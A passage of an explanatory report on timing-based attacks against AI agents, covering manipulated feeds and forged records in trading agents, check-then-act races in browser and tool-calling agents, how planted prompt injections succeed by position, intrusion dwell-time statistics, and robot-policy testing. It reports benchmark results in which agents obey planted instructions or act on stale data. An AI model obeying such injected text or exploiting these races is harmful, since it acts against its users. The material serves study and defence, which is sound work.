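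The largest loss came from a different deception, which made the fixed-sequence agent act at every step as if it still owned a certain stock. The agent kept selling shares it no longer had, which the simulation allowed as short selling (a bet on a falling price), and it lost money when the price rose. The reverse deception made the flexible agent keep buying, and it happened to profit.

Most of these attacks were persistent, supplying false information throughout the month. The forged trades were closer to a brief attack, because the attacker added them to the agent's records only at intervals. But they stayed there, and the agent treated them as its own history in every later session. The AFM describes a similar weakness in cryptocurrency trading agents, where a planted message can remain in the agent's memory and influence its decisions long afterwards.

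In another test, the price feed worked normally until a chosen date, then showed Microsoft and Apple shares falling by about 60 per cent. The agent spent 78 per cent of its cash on them. The next day the reported prices recovered and the agent sold everything. On the third day it wrongly treated the Apple shares as still in its account and made no trades. The two days of extreme prices seem to have caused this error, but this was a single run and the model might have lost track for other reasons.

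All these attacks except the false news require access to the agent's tools, records or instructions, which Wang and Saxena's attacker does not have. The results come from one month, and the tables include no error ranges, so small differences in returns may be due to chance.

### Retail accounts and regulators in 2026

In April 2026, the AFM wrote that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not yet widespread and that people usually still set the approvals. Private investors soon gained easier access to such trading. In May, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents from other companies to their accounts, and its competitors Interactive Brokers and Public.com introduced their own AI agents or similar connections, according to Wang and Saxena. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) notes that the launch came while the SEC and the CFTC, the two main American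 market regulators, were still working out their approach to AI.

Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, and five colleagues wrote to the SEC on 23 June. They asked 13 questions, including whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents acting on manipulated information or social media rumours, and whether similar agents might all trade the same way. They also asked about limits on funding and order size, and pointed out that brokers' terms disclaim any duty to supervise or audit the agents that customers connect.

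They asked for answers by 31 July. The blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August, though the SEC may have answered privately (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026). The blog also summarises a May speech in which the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that regulated firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy. It is less clear who has deployed an agent when the broker provides the account, another company provides the model and the customer connects the two. In the same speech, Atkins said of blockchain-based finance that software does not always fit the legal categories of broker, exchange and clearing agency, because one program may do the work of several within seconds (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, 2026).

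FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has relied on its existing rules. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* states that these rules apply whatever technology a firm uses and adds no new requirements for agents. FINRA had also asked firms to report their experience with agents but had not yet made formal rule changes, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*.

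The AFM proposes that a named person or company be responsible for every agent that can place or cancel orders, and for any agents that those agents create. It also proposes that firms test whether their models react to the same signal at the same moment as other firms' models. It says the European Union's ban on market manipulation may need to be interpreted more broadly to clearly cover someone who plants false data for trading programs to read but never places an order.

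Rules about responsibility can deter an attacker or compensate a victim, but a false headline has its effect before anyone applies them. Limits on order size and a requirement that the customer approve each order both take effect before the trade. However, an agent that needs approval is no longer a decision system in the sense used here, and its owner gives up much of the speed that made it attractive. Approval is also an imperfect check on false news because people can be fooled too. If Hunsader is right about 2013, people were the first to sell on the AP post.

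## AI agents that check first and act later

A trading agent can make a bad trade because a headline is false. An agent can also make a mistake by acting on information that was true when it checked but has since changed, a flaw called time of check to time of use. The flaw is decades old, but it matters more for agents built on language models because they are slow.

### The gap between looking and acting

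A language-model agent works in a loop that starts with an observation, such as a screenshot of a web page or the contents of a file returned by a tool. The model reasons about the observation and chooses an action, such as a click or another tool call. The agent's software carries out the action, and the loop starts again with a new observation. While the model reasons, it works from the old observation, even if the page or file has since changed.

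*Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian et al., 2026) measured the delay between observation and action in five agents that operate Android phones. The average delay ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. Things can go wrong in that time even without an attacker. If a call comes in while the agent is preparing to tap "send", the tap may land on the button that answers the phone. Some developers make agents reason for longer as a safety measure, which also lengthens the delay.

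In the classic version of the flaw, a program with special privileges checks that a user is allowed to open the file with a certain name, then opens the file with that name. Between the two steps, someone can make the name refer to a different file, which the program then opens even though the user has no right to it. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two general remedies. The program can open the file first, then check and use it through that open connection, so that changing what the name refers to has no effect. Or the operating system can check and open the file in a single operation.

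One of their test cases for web agents shows the same flaw. The user tells the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The times below are invented.

| Time | Price on the page | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | $500 | Takes a snapshot of the page |
| 0 to 10 s | $500, then $700 from the sixth second | Compares $500 with $600 and decides to buy |
| 10 s | $700 | Clicks "buy" |

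The agent reasons correctly from the price it read. In the test case, the next page does not show the new price, so the agent has no second chance to notice the change and is effectively committed once it clicks.

Someone who controls the page needs to change it only once, at any moment in the ten seconds between the snapshot and the click, so this takes little precision. They don't have to lie, because the ticket really did cost $500 at first and $700 later.

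### How often agents make such plans

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), an earlier paper with the same main title, introduced the first benchmark for this flaw in language-model agents. Lilienthal and Hong took 66 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing set of 97 tasks involving simulated bank accounts, workplace messages, travel bookings and office files. They left out tasks that need only one tool call and those meant for testing other attacks. They labelled 56 of the 66 by hand as potentially vulnerable, because one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call depends on it staying the same.

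The researchers then had GPT-4o plan all 66 tasks, and 55 of its plans left an opportunity for an attack. They did not change anything between the check and the action, so they did not measure how often an attack would succeed.

They tried three defences.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
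| Integrity monitoring | A monitor halts the agent before it completes a pair of tool calls that GPT-4o has labelled as risky | It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's plans |
| Fused tools | The software runs a risky pair of calls as one operation | The average gap between the calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

Rewriting probably achieved so little because the requests were already explicit and left the agent few choices. The monitor missed at least three quarters of the vulnerable cases because it judged tools only by their descriptions and ignored the user's request. It seems to have raised few or no false alarms, judging from Lilienthal and Hong's overall accuracy scores, but only ten of the tasks were safe.

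Fusing tools worked best. The times in the table come from the messaging tasks, but using all three defences together on the 66 tasks shrank the gap about as much, from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. Fusing still depends on the monitor, because the software can fuse only pairs that GPT-4o has labelled as risky.

With all three defences, the share of executed tasks containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent, or from about eight tasks to five. The 12 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 55 tasks, or 83 per cent, that had vulnerable plans. Perhaps it includes only the cases the monitor detected, since 14 per cent of 55 is also about eight.

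There is still little research on this flaw in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers on it, one by Lilienthal and Hong and one on browser agents.

### Web pages that change within a single step

Lilienthal and Hong studied gaps between one tool call and the next. Jiang and colleagues studied changes within a single step, while the model is still deciding where to click. They tested ten open-source browser agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. The changes were of three kinds:

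- **Layout:** a pop-up covers the button the agent was going to click, for example.
- **Data:** a price rises or an item sells out.
- **Expiry:** a one-time password runs out before the agent submits it.

The ten agents failed in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case. All of them failed every time the data changed or a code expired. Three withstood the layout changes because they can select a button by its identity in the page's code, so a pop-up in the same place does not receive the click. The other seven clicked on a position on the screen.

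The researchers timed the changes on their own pages to happen while the agents were planning, which partly explains the high failure rate. In two of the real cases, the agent had to report a share or Bitcoin price that changes every few seconds, so a person reading the price aloud could also give an outdated figure. The study therefore shows that agents rarely notice a change, but it does not show how often such changes cause harm on ordinary websites.

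Jiang and colleagues added a check for page changes just before each action. While the model is reasoning, the browser records changes to the page's structure and text and to the size of its elements. If nothing has changed, the agent acts. Otherwise, it stops and alerts the user. They tested the check on a sample agent from OpenAI, running each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent went wrong in every case without the check but never with it. Simply warning the model that pages may change made no measurable difference.

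The check adds less than 0.05 seconds to each step. It leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning. An attacker can still try to hit that gap. Suppose planning takes between a and b seconds, with every duration equally likely, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds. An attacker who changes the page once then succeeds with a probability of at most

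w / (b − a),

provided that w is smaller than b − a. Jiang and colleagues estimated that planning took 10 to 15 seconds, which gives 0.13 / 5, or 2.6 per cent. In practice, the attack succeeded twice in 1,000 attempts when they always changed the page at the same time, and three times in 1,000 when they varied the time at random. Real planning times do not fit the formula exactly, which may be why the attack did so much worse.

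This protection depends on the attacker not knowing how long the agent will plan. If the planning time varied by only half a second, the formula would give 26 per cent. Some agents may be that predictable. One of the phone agents that Qian and colleagues measured averaged between 5.50 and 5.58 seconds on each of three tasks.

The main drawback of the check is false alarms. Many pages change constantly for harmless reasons, such as rotating advertisements, and each change can stop the agent. The tests also count stopping as a success. An agent that stops because a password has expired has avoided a mistake, but the user is still not logged in.

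### Making the check and the action inseparable

An operation is *atomic* if nothing else can happen between its parts. An atomic operation removes the gap between checking and acting, which re-checking only shortens. To buy the plane ticket atomically, the agent would send the airline's server the instruction "sell me this ticket if it costs at most $600", and the server would compare the price and make the sale in one operation. Agents have no general way to do this on ordinary web pages, because a page's scripts keep running whatever the agent does. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent briefly freeze part of a page or attach a condition to a click.

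Databases already offer atomic operations. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested them on 16 kinds of action an agent might take in a company's computer systems, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. In one example, an agent reads that a dataset has passed validation and prepares to release it. Before the release, somebody may add a harmless audit note, or the data may fail a new validation. Either event changes the record's version number.

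The table shows what happened when the researchers placed a change exactly between the check and the action.

| Safeguard | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Harmful changes that got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Separate re-check, then action | 0% | 100% |
| Atomic, blocks after any change in the system | 100% | 0% |
| Atomic, blocks if the record's version has changed | 80% | 0% |
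| Atomic, blocks if a safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 0% |

With this timing, the separate re-check was no better than no safeguard. But when changes came at random moments, at most 0.2 per cent of actions with a re-check were unsafe, compared with up to 66 per cent without any safeguard. Re-checking therefore works well against accidents and attackers who cannot time their changes precisely, but not against an attacker who can reliably make a change between the re-check and the action.

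The atomic check of safety conditions took 0.19 milliseconds, no longer than an unprotected action, but somebody has to list every condition beforehand. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that were missing from the list, such as an approval that had expired or a new job that needed the file the agent was about to delete. The condition check missed all five. The version check, which blocks a lot of harmless work, caught three of them because those changes affected the record itself.

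The version check worked only if ordinary software stored the version number. When the language models had to supply it, 4.9 per cent of actions were unsafe, because they sometimes gave a different number from the one they had read. These were small open models, and larger ones may copy numbers more reliably.

An agent may also repeat an unsafe action after it is blocked. The models did this after 48.2 per cent of blocks when the software reported only that the version had changed and supplied a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate was 1.6 per cent when the software reported which condition had failed and gave the current value.

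Atomic operations also prevent the model from reasoning about the result of the check before it acts. They work when the condition is a fixed rule, such as "buy if the price is at most $600", but not when it needs judgment, such as "reply if the email seems genuine". Fused tools have the same limitation because they save time by removing the model's reasoning between the two calls.

Other actions take effect in somebody else's system, where the agent's software cannot make them atomic. *Atomix* (2026) describes an agent that books a trip by holding a flight, reserving a hotel and sending a confirmation email. If the agent has to undo these steps, the airline refunds the hold and the hotel charges a cancellation fee, but nobody can take back the email. The Atomix system runs tools when the agent calls them but waits to make their effects permanent until it determines that this is safe. *Cordon*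 (2026) describes a system that holds back all external effects until it has validated the whole task. Both systems commit later, which gives more time to discover a mistake but delays the email, and a ticket may sell out during the wait.

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) proposes updating the agent's information instead. The software tracks which file or database record each piece of information came from and replaces that information when it observes a change in the source. This helps only with changes the software can observe.

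### When the false information is already there

None of these methods helps if the information is false when the agent first reads it and stays the same until the agent acts. If a dishonest seller lists a used laptop as new, a re-check will show only that the page has not changed, and an atomic purchase will ensure only that the listing still describes the laptop as new. The agent would need an independent source to detect the seller's lie or a fabricated news report.

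Re-checking at least forces an attacker to keep false information in place for longer. A false price that otherwise had to be on the page only when the agent took its snapshot must now stay there for the full ten seconds of planning, because correcting it sooner would count as a change and stop the purchase.

### Early and late instructions

Prompt injection usually relies on text planted in advance. An email containing an injected instruction may sit in an inbox for days before an agent opens it, so the attacker does not need to act at a precise moment. But the agent's response may depend on whether it reads the instruction early or late in a task.

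In the *ToolHazard* experiments, planted instructions worked better the sooner the agent met them. The benchmark has 87 tasks, averaging about 16 steps each, in 28 simulated environments such as a hospital billing system. The researchers looked for places where an attacker could write text that the agent would later read, then compared the same type of instruction at the earliest such place, the second earliest and a random one. In the benchmark's main tests, this type of attack succeeded between 31 and 76 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

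Within a single tool response, position had the opposite effect. An instruction in the last part worked better than one elsewhere, perhaps because models give more weight to the most recent text.

In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to malicious instructions that appeared late in a task, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to ones that appeared early. An early instruction was visible in the agent's first screenshot, for instance in the first email in the inbox, while a late one might be in the last email. The benchmark has 306 cases in which an agent sees a malicious instruction on the screen. The timing comparison used email and messaging tasks, and both Anthropic models could control a whole computer.

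Chance may explain some of this difference. The benchmark has only 39 email and messaging cases for these agents. In the main tests, the attacks succeeded in 37 to 51 per cent of these cases on average, but the results varied considerably between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points for Sonnet 3.7 on email.

An attack's success rate also depends on both whether the agent reaches the planted instruction and whether it then obeys. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) counts these separately. The study gave GPT-4o-mini 20 office tasks, each designed to take three tool calls, and planted an instruction in the result of one call.

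| Call with the instruction | Never reached it | Reached it but did not obey | Obeyed | Obeyed, as a share of those that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 6 | 12 | 67% |
| Second | 13 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| Third | 13 | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| Fourth | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The success rate fell from 60 per cent at the first call to 20 per cent at the second, mainly because the agent had often finished the task after one call. Among the runs that reached the instruction, the rate fell only from 67 to 57 per cent. This rate was lower still for later calls, but so few runs got that far that the decline could be due to chance. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, never obeyed an instruction, partly because it often used no tools and so never saw one.

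Unread instructions probably explain less of the pattern in *ToolHazard*, which placed instructions only where an agent had read while doing the task undisturbed. Early instructions may have had another advantage there, because they left the agent more steps to carry them out.

The agent's current activity may matter more than the number of steps it has taken. Cao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, attempted the malicious task 97 per cent of the time when the user asked it to reply to emails, but only 17 per cent of the time when the user asked for a summary. This may be because many of the planted instructions asked the agent to send something, which is similar to writing replies. If so, the agent is most vulnerable when it is doing something similar to what the attacker wants, and that can happen early or late. The trading agent's response to false news also depended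 on what it was about to do.

Rashidi suggests limiting the work of defence by cleaning only the first tool result. In his tests, this would have prevented 12 of the 18 successful attacks. But this result depends on the tasks being short, often ending after one call. In a task with 16 steps, most of what the agent reads comes later, and an attacker who knew about the defence could plant the instruction in a later result. The results for Sonnet 3.5 also suggest that a late instruction can work at least as well as an early one. Sonnet 3.7, the next version, showed the opposite pattern, so a defence designed around the stage where one model is weakest could fail after an update.

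## Time to detection in computer intrusions

The best-known measure among firms that investigate break-ins to computer networks is *dwell time*, the number of days from the first compromise of a system until someone detects it. Most of these intrusions target ordinary servers and office accounts and involve no AI or other decision system. Security firms treat a fall in dwell time as a sign of better defence, but it is weak evidence of better defence against attacks that do their harm in seconds. An agent that checks a price and then buys, for example, can go wrong within ten seconds.

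### How Mandiant measures dwell time

Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, has tracked time to detection since 2011, according to TechTarget (2024). Investigators must reconstruct the first compromise in each case from logs and other traces. Mandiant publishes the median because a few intrusions that lasted years would distort the mean.

| Year of the investigations | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
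| 2015 | 146 days |
| 2021 | 21 days |
| 2022 | 16 days |
| 2023 | 10 days |
| 2024 | 11 days |
| 2025 | 14 days |

The oldest figure comes from Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which summarizes a news report, and the figures for 2021 and 2022 come from ITWeb's *Global median dwell time declines to just over two weeks* (2023). The latest comes from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which attributes the rise mainly to espionage and to North Koreans who obtain remote IT jobs. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives spies continued access, lasted 393 days on average. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so investigators may be unable to tell how these intruders got in and may date the first compromise too late, which would make the published dwell time too short.

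The median also depends on the mix of cases. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8 per cent in 2024. The mix shifted the other way in 2023, when ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, rose from 18 to 23 per cent of cases. Google Cloud's *Mandiant's M-Trends Report Reveals New Insights from Frontline Cyber Investigations* (2024) gives this as the likely reason the median fell that year.

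If an investigator has five cases with dwell times of 2, 5, 14, 60 and 122 days, the median is 14 days. Adding two ransomware cases of one day each lowers the median to 5 days, even though detection has not improved.

All these figures come from one firm's investigations, which took more than 500,000 hours in 2025. Writing about an earlier edition, SecurityWeek cautioned that such data are not complete or accurate for the whole world. They leave out undiscovered intrusions and presumably most of those that a company's own software stopped immediately.

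Sophos, another firm, reports a very different median dwell time for its clients in *Nowhere, man* (2026). It was three days across 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Of the victims, 84 per cent had fewer than 1,000 employees. The median was two days for customers whose systems Sophos was already monitoring and five days for organisations that hired its investigators to respond to an incident.

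### What a shorter dwell time achieves

A company can reduce its dwell time by finding intruders who stay, for example by keeping logs for longer and looking for unusual log-ins. This is worth doing against spies. If a spy would otherwise copy new documents every day for 122 days, finding the spy after 61 days prevents about half the loss.

However, dwell time ends when the victim learns of the intrusion from anyone, including the intruder. In 44 per cent of the ransomware cases in Mandiant's data, the victim first heard of the attack from the attackers. If a criminal locks every file within two days and leaves a ransom note, the dwell time is two days, just as it would be if a security team had caught the criminal in that time before any damage. The median can therefore fall simply because criminals act faster.

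Two invented companies show why the timing of the harm matters. Each discovers an intruder after 14 days and needs another 12 hours to shut the intruder out. At the first company, the intruder explores the network for 10 days and then copies the customer database. At the second, the intruder breaks in just before the daily payments go out and changes the account number on one of them. The money is gone five minutes after the break-in, and the intruder stays in the network but does nothing more.

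Both companies then improve their detection so that they would notice an intruder after one day.

| | Database theft | Changed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Time from break-in to harm | 10 days | 5 minutes |
| Detection after 14 days, containment after 14.5 | Data stolen | Money gone |
| Detection after 1 day, containment after 1.5 | Data safe | Money gone |
| The same, but payments to changed accounts wait 2 days | Data safe | Money safe |

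The better detection saves the first company but does not help the second, which would have had to detect and stop the intruder more than 4,000 times faster than it originally did. Delaying the payment is much easier, and it moves the commitment point, as the tray under the parcel gate does.

### Comparing time to harm with time to containment

A more useful measure would compare two times for the same intrusion, both counted from the first compromise. *Time to harm* runs until the victim can no longer undo the damage. *Time to containment* runs until the intruder can no longer cause such irreversible damage, so it includes the response as well as detection. The defender succeeds if containment comes first, which is Schwartau's inequality applied to a single break-in.

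The figure to publish is the share of intrusions that the victim contained before the harm, because comparing medians can hide late containment. Suppose one victim will suffer harm after one hour unless it contains the intrusion first, and it takes two hours. A second has five days and takes seven, and a third has six days and takes one. The median time to harm is five days and the median time to containment is one day, but two of the three victims are too late.

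That share is hard to calculate for particular kinds of harm, because when containment succeeds, nobody learns what the harm would have been or when it would have occurred. Companies can estimate it with red teams, testers who attack a network with its owner's permission. A company could record in each test whether its staff stopped the team in time. Google Cloud reported in 2024 that Mandiant's red teams took five to seven days on average to achieve their objectives. To learn about very fast attacks, a company would also have to give the testers a target they can damage in minutes.

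Among published measures, Sophos's figures on data theft come closest to showing how long after the harm defenders detected an attack. Intruders typically stole data about 79 hours after the attack began and 1.9 hours before anyone detected them. Defenders were typically less than two hours late, which a dwell time of three days does not show. Detecting intruders two hours sooner would not necessarily have saved the data, since the theft itself may have raised the alarm in some cases. The figures also leave out intruders whom defenders stopped before they stole anything.

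*Breakout time* covers an earlier step, which CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, defines as the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. Criminal groups took an average of 29 minutes in 2025, 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. The fastest took 27 seconds. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) compares this with an older industry target of one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and 60 to fix it. A team that needs the full 60 minutes will usually be too late to keep the intruder on one machine.

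Breakout time is usually shorter than time to harm, because an intruder who has reached a second machine may not have done lasting harm yet. But some intruders can do harm without a second machine. The invented payment fraud required only one account, and in one real intrusion that CrowdStrike investigated, data began to leave the network within four minutes of the break-in.

### The hand-off between criminal groups

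Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in, often with malicious advertisements or fake browser updates, and then pass their access to another group that carries out the main attack. M-Trends 2026 reports that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The fall probably reflects a change in how these groups do business more than faster hacking. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), it now increasingly installs the second group's preferred software during the original infection. The second group then has access almost at once but can begin its attack whenever it likes, so the 22 seconds does not measure the time to harm.

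In 2022, a company that removed the first group's software after an hour would usually have prevented the hand-off to the second group. In 2025, it would have been too late for that, though perhaps still in time to prevent the ransomware. Mandiant advises security teams to treat apparently minor infections as urgent and remove them before anyone in the second group starts working in the network by hand. Attackers got in through an earlier compromise in 30 per cent of the ransomware attacks Mandiant investigated, twice the share in 2024.

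### Fast attacks that need slow preparation

Dwell time remains useful against many attacks that end quickly, because the intruder often needs days to prepare them. In Sophos' cases, intruders typically took 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls accounts and permissions on many company networks. They typically stole data three days later. A company that removed them within a day would have done so more than two days before the typical theft, however quickly they could copy the data. Several of the earlier attacks also take time to prepare. The attacker in the simulated chemical plant has to learn how the plant behaves, and an attacker who falsifies a robot's camera images first has to get into the camera or the network.

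An intruder who waits for a good moment to strike gives the defender still more time to notice, as does a state that saves a secret means of attack for a crisis. An intruder who is ready at noon and waits until midnight, for example, gives the defender twelve more hours, but then strikes when fewer people are at work to respond. Sophos found that intruders launched 88 per cent of ransomware outside business hours, and that the share for data theft was 79 per cent. If business hours are 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. from Monday to Friday, chance alone would put about 70 per cent of attacks outside them, only a little below the figure for data theft. The hours from 11 p.m. to 3 a.m. give stronger evidence of a preference, because 37 per cent of attacks took place in that sixth of the day.

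This argument applies only if the attacker prepares inside the victim's systems. Nobody broke into the Tesla that stopped for a sign in an advertisement, and a false headline can reach a trading agent through its ordinary news feed. Dwell time isn't defined for these attacks because no system is compromised. They may also take a long time to prepare, but the preparation happens where the victim isn't watching.

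### Attackers with AI agents in late 2026

The 2025 dwell times mostly describe intrusions by people. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Sophos' investigators confirmed only one case in which an attacker used generative AI, to make a fake video that the intended victim promptly reported.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its statement, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns software, originally made for red teams, that lets a language model search for weaknesses in a network and exploit them. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), a CyberScoop article, reports that the NCSC found the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but saw no new kinds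 of weakness or attack. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC also said a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

Individual cases give some idea of how fast intrusions can be. Johnson quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, on an attack against a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. On 13 November the FBI warned about Artex, a tool that automates cyberattacks. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that some intrusions using Artex went from the choice of a target to privileged access in under three hours.

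These are examples, not averages, so they don't show how much faster a typical intrusion has become. They also don't measure dwell time, which starts only at the first compromise. If an agent finds a way in within 90 minutes instead of two weeks, dwell time is unchanged, but the defender has almost two weeks less to repair the flaw.

AI agents could lower the median dwell time while doing more damage. They make many rapid attempts, which the NCSC considers easy to detect, although it warns that future tools may be quieter. According to Greig, Artex also sets off alarms but works so fast that defenders struggle to keep up. Detecting such an attack sooner helps only if defenders also respond faster.

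In its notice of 5 December, the FBI therefore recommends that basic containment run automatically (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Software would revoke stolen passwords and isolate affected machines, and staff would review these steps afterwards. The FBI also wants a person to approve payments before they are made. The two recommendations are consistent because a company can usually reconnect a machine that it isolated by mistake but may never recover a payment.

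Automatic containment is a decision system, even when it follows a fixed rule and uses no AI. An attacker who can imitate the signs of an intrusion could make it disconnect a healthy machine, which would be serious in a hospital or a power station. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. Revoking a password is simpler and needs no AI, and doing so by mistake mostly just delays an employee by a few minutes.

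## Why tests miss failures confined to a moment

Dwell time describes intrusions that have already happened. Developers want to find a critical window before an attacker does, so they disturb the system in tests and count how often it fails. If the window is short, most of these disturbances fall outside it.

Suppose a task has 1,000 time steps, and a false observation causes a failure at only 5 of them. A tester who perturbs one step chosen at random has a 0.5 per cent chance of hitting a decisive one. The chance of missing all five in n independent tests is

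(1 − 5/1,000)ⁿ.

| Random tests | Chance of missing all five decisive steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 300 | 22% |
| 600 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

The tester therefore needs about 600 tests for a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit. If a perturbation at a decisive step causes a failure only half the time, the number doubles to about 1,200. If the tester never tests the same step twice, the 600 falls to about 450.

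Finding one decisive step takes far fewer tests than finding all five. Hitting each at least once with 95 per cent probability takes about 4,600 random tests. A developer who repairs the first weakness and stops there may leave four others.

### Habits that hide brief failures

Some common ways of testing, such as averaging accuracy over time steps, make such failures even harder to see. A driving agent that chooses the right action at 999 of the 1,000 steps in each episode is 99.9 per cent accurate, but if its one mistake takes the car off the road, it fails every episode.

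Another habit is to change the conditions only at the start. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *LIBERO-MAX* that many simulated robot tests move the camera or add noise before the first action and leave the change in place throughout. They ran each of 8,000 cases twice, with identical actions until the gripper came near the object. At that point in the second run, they made a change, such as moving the object, shifting the camera or adding noise to the image. The changes lowered the success rates of all fourteen robot policies by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points.

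For three of the policies, Zhang and colleagues also shifted the camera from the start of the task. In 84 of the 3,000 combinations of policy and case, the robot succeeded with the original camera and with the camera shifted from the start, but failed when the camera shifted partway through. A test that shifted the camera only at the start would have missed all 84 failures. Some of these may be borderline cases in which any small difference could have changed the result.

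A tester can also attack at fixed intervals. *ARB4WM*, the benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of the world, includes attacks on every second, fourth or sixth frame, on every frame, and on either half of the episode. The table shows the results for one agent, R2-Dreamer, on four simulated control tasks. Scores are averaged over several perturbation sizes, and a perfect score is 1.

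| Frames altered | Score with random noise | Score under the most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Every second frame | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Altering every sixth frame did hardly more damage than random noise, but that doesn't show the agent is safe from an attacker who can alter only one frame in six. The fixed schedule ignores what is happening in the task. It always hits a window of six or more frames, though perhaps only once, and it misses a single decisive frame five times out of six. If the decisive frame comes at the same step in every episode, repeating the test doesn't help. Kos and Song's attack on every tenth frame in Pong did little damage because it ignored the state of the game.

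The first half of the episode was more vulnerable than the second, even though the attack altered the same number of frames in each. These agents carry a memory from step to step, so an early error can affect every later step.

A fourth habit is to compare only the final success rates. HiMem-WAM, one of the policies that Zhang and colleagues tested, succeeded in 72.5 per cent of cases with the original camera and in 72.6 per cent when the camera shifted partway through. The rates are nearly equal because the shift made the policy fail in 66 cases where it had succeeded and succeed in 67 where it had failed. An attacker who can identify those 66 cases can use the shift to make the policy fail.

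### Three matched runs

A camera that is in the wrong place from the start of a task changes everything the robot does afterwards. That run and one in which the camera moves later therefore have different histories, which makes them hard to compare. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) mostly solved this problem by adding a third run.

The tests use a simulated robot arm that receives five instructions in a row and has up to 360 steps for each. One of the five is the affected instruction. The simulator runs each case three times, with identical actions until that instruction begins:

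- **No change:** the robot continues undisturbed.
- **Change from the start:** the change is in place when the affected instruction begins.
- **Change mid-motion:** the same change arrives while the robot is carrying out the instruction.

Let B, P and M be the success rates on the affected instruction in these three runs, in the same order. The total effect of a mid-motion change is then

M − B = (P − B) + (M − P).

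The first bracket is the *configuration effect*, the loss from working in the changed world at all. The second is the *timing effect*, the additional loss or gain from encountering the change partway through. A test without the middle run measures only the sum of the two.

| Run | Average of ten policies, eight kinds of change | One policy (X-VLA), camera shift only |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 69.9% | 82.8% |
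| Change from the start | 60.5% | 49.4% |
| Change mid-motion | 63.0% | 63.8% |

X-VLA lost 33.4 points when the camera was shifted from the start and 19.0 points when the shift came mid-motion.

Pakdamansavoji fixed the hypotheses in advance and then ran 1,526 new cases on each of ten policies. Over the eight main kinds of change, every policy lost between 4.4 and 9.9 points when the change came mid-motion. These figures understate the effect of a change that actually occurs, because cases where the change never took place count as unaffected. This happened in 19 to 55 per cent of cases, depending on the policy, often because the robot had already failed an earlier instruction.

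The changes also reduced the robot's success on the following instruction, by 5.0 to 16.8 points among cases in which it completed the affected instruction both with and without the change. A test that ended with the affected instruction would have counted these cases as full recoveries. However, most of the changes stayed in place, and the later loss was about the same when the change had been there from the start. The changes were probably still hindering the robot, so this isn't evidence that a brief disturbance has lasting effects.

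### Changes that did less harm mid-motion

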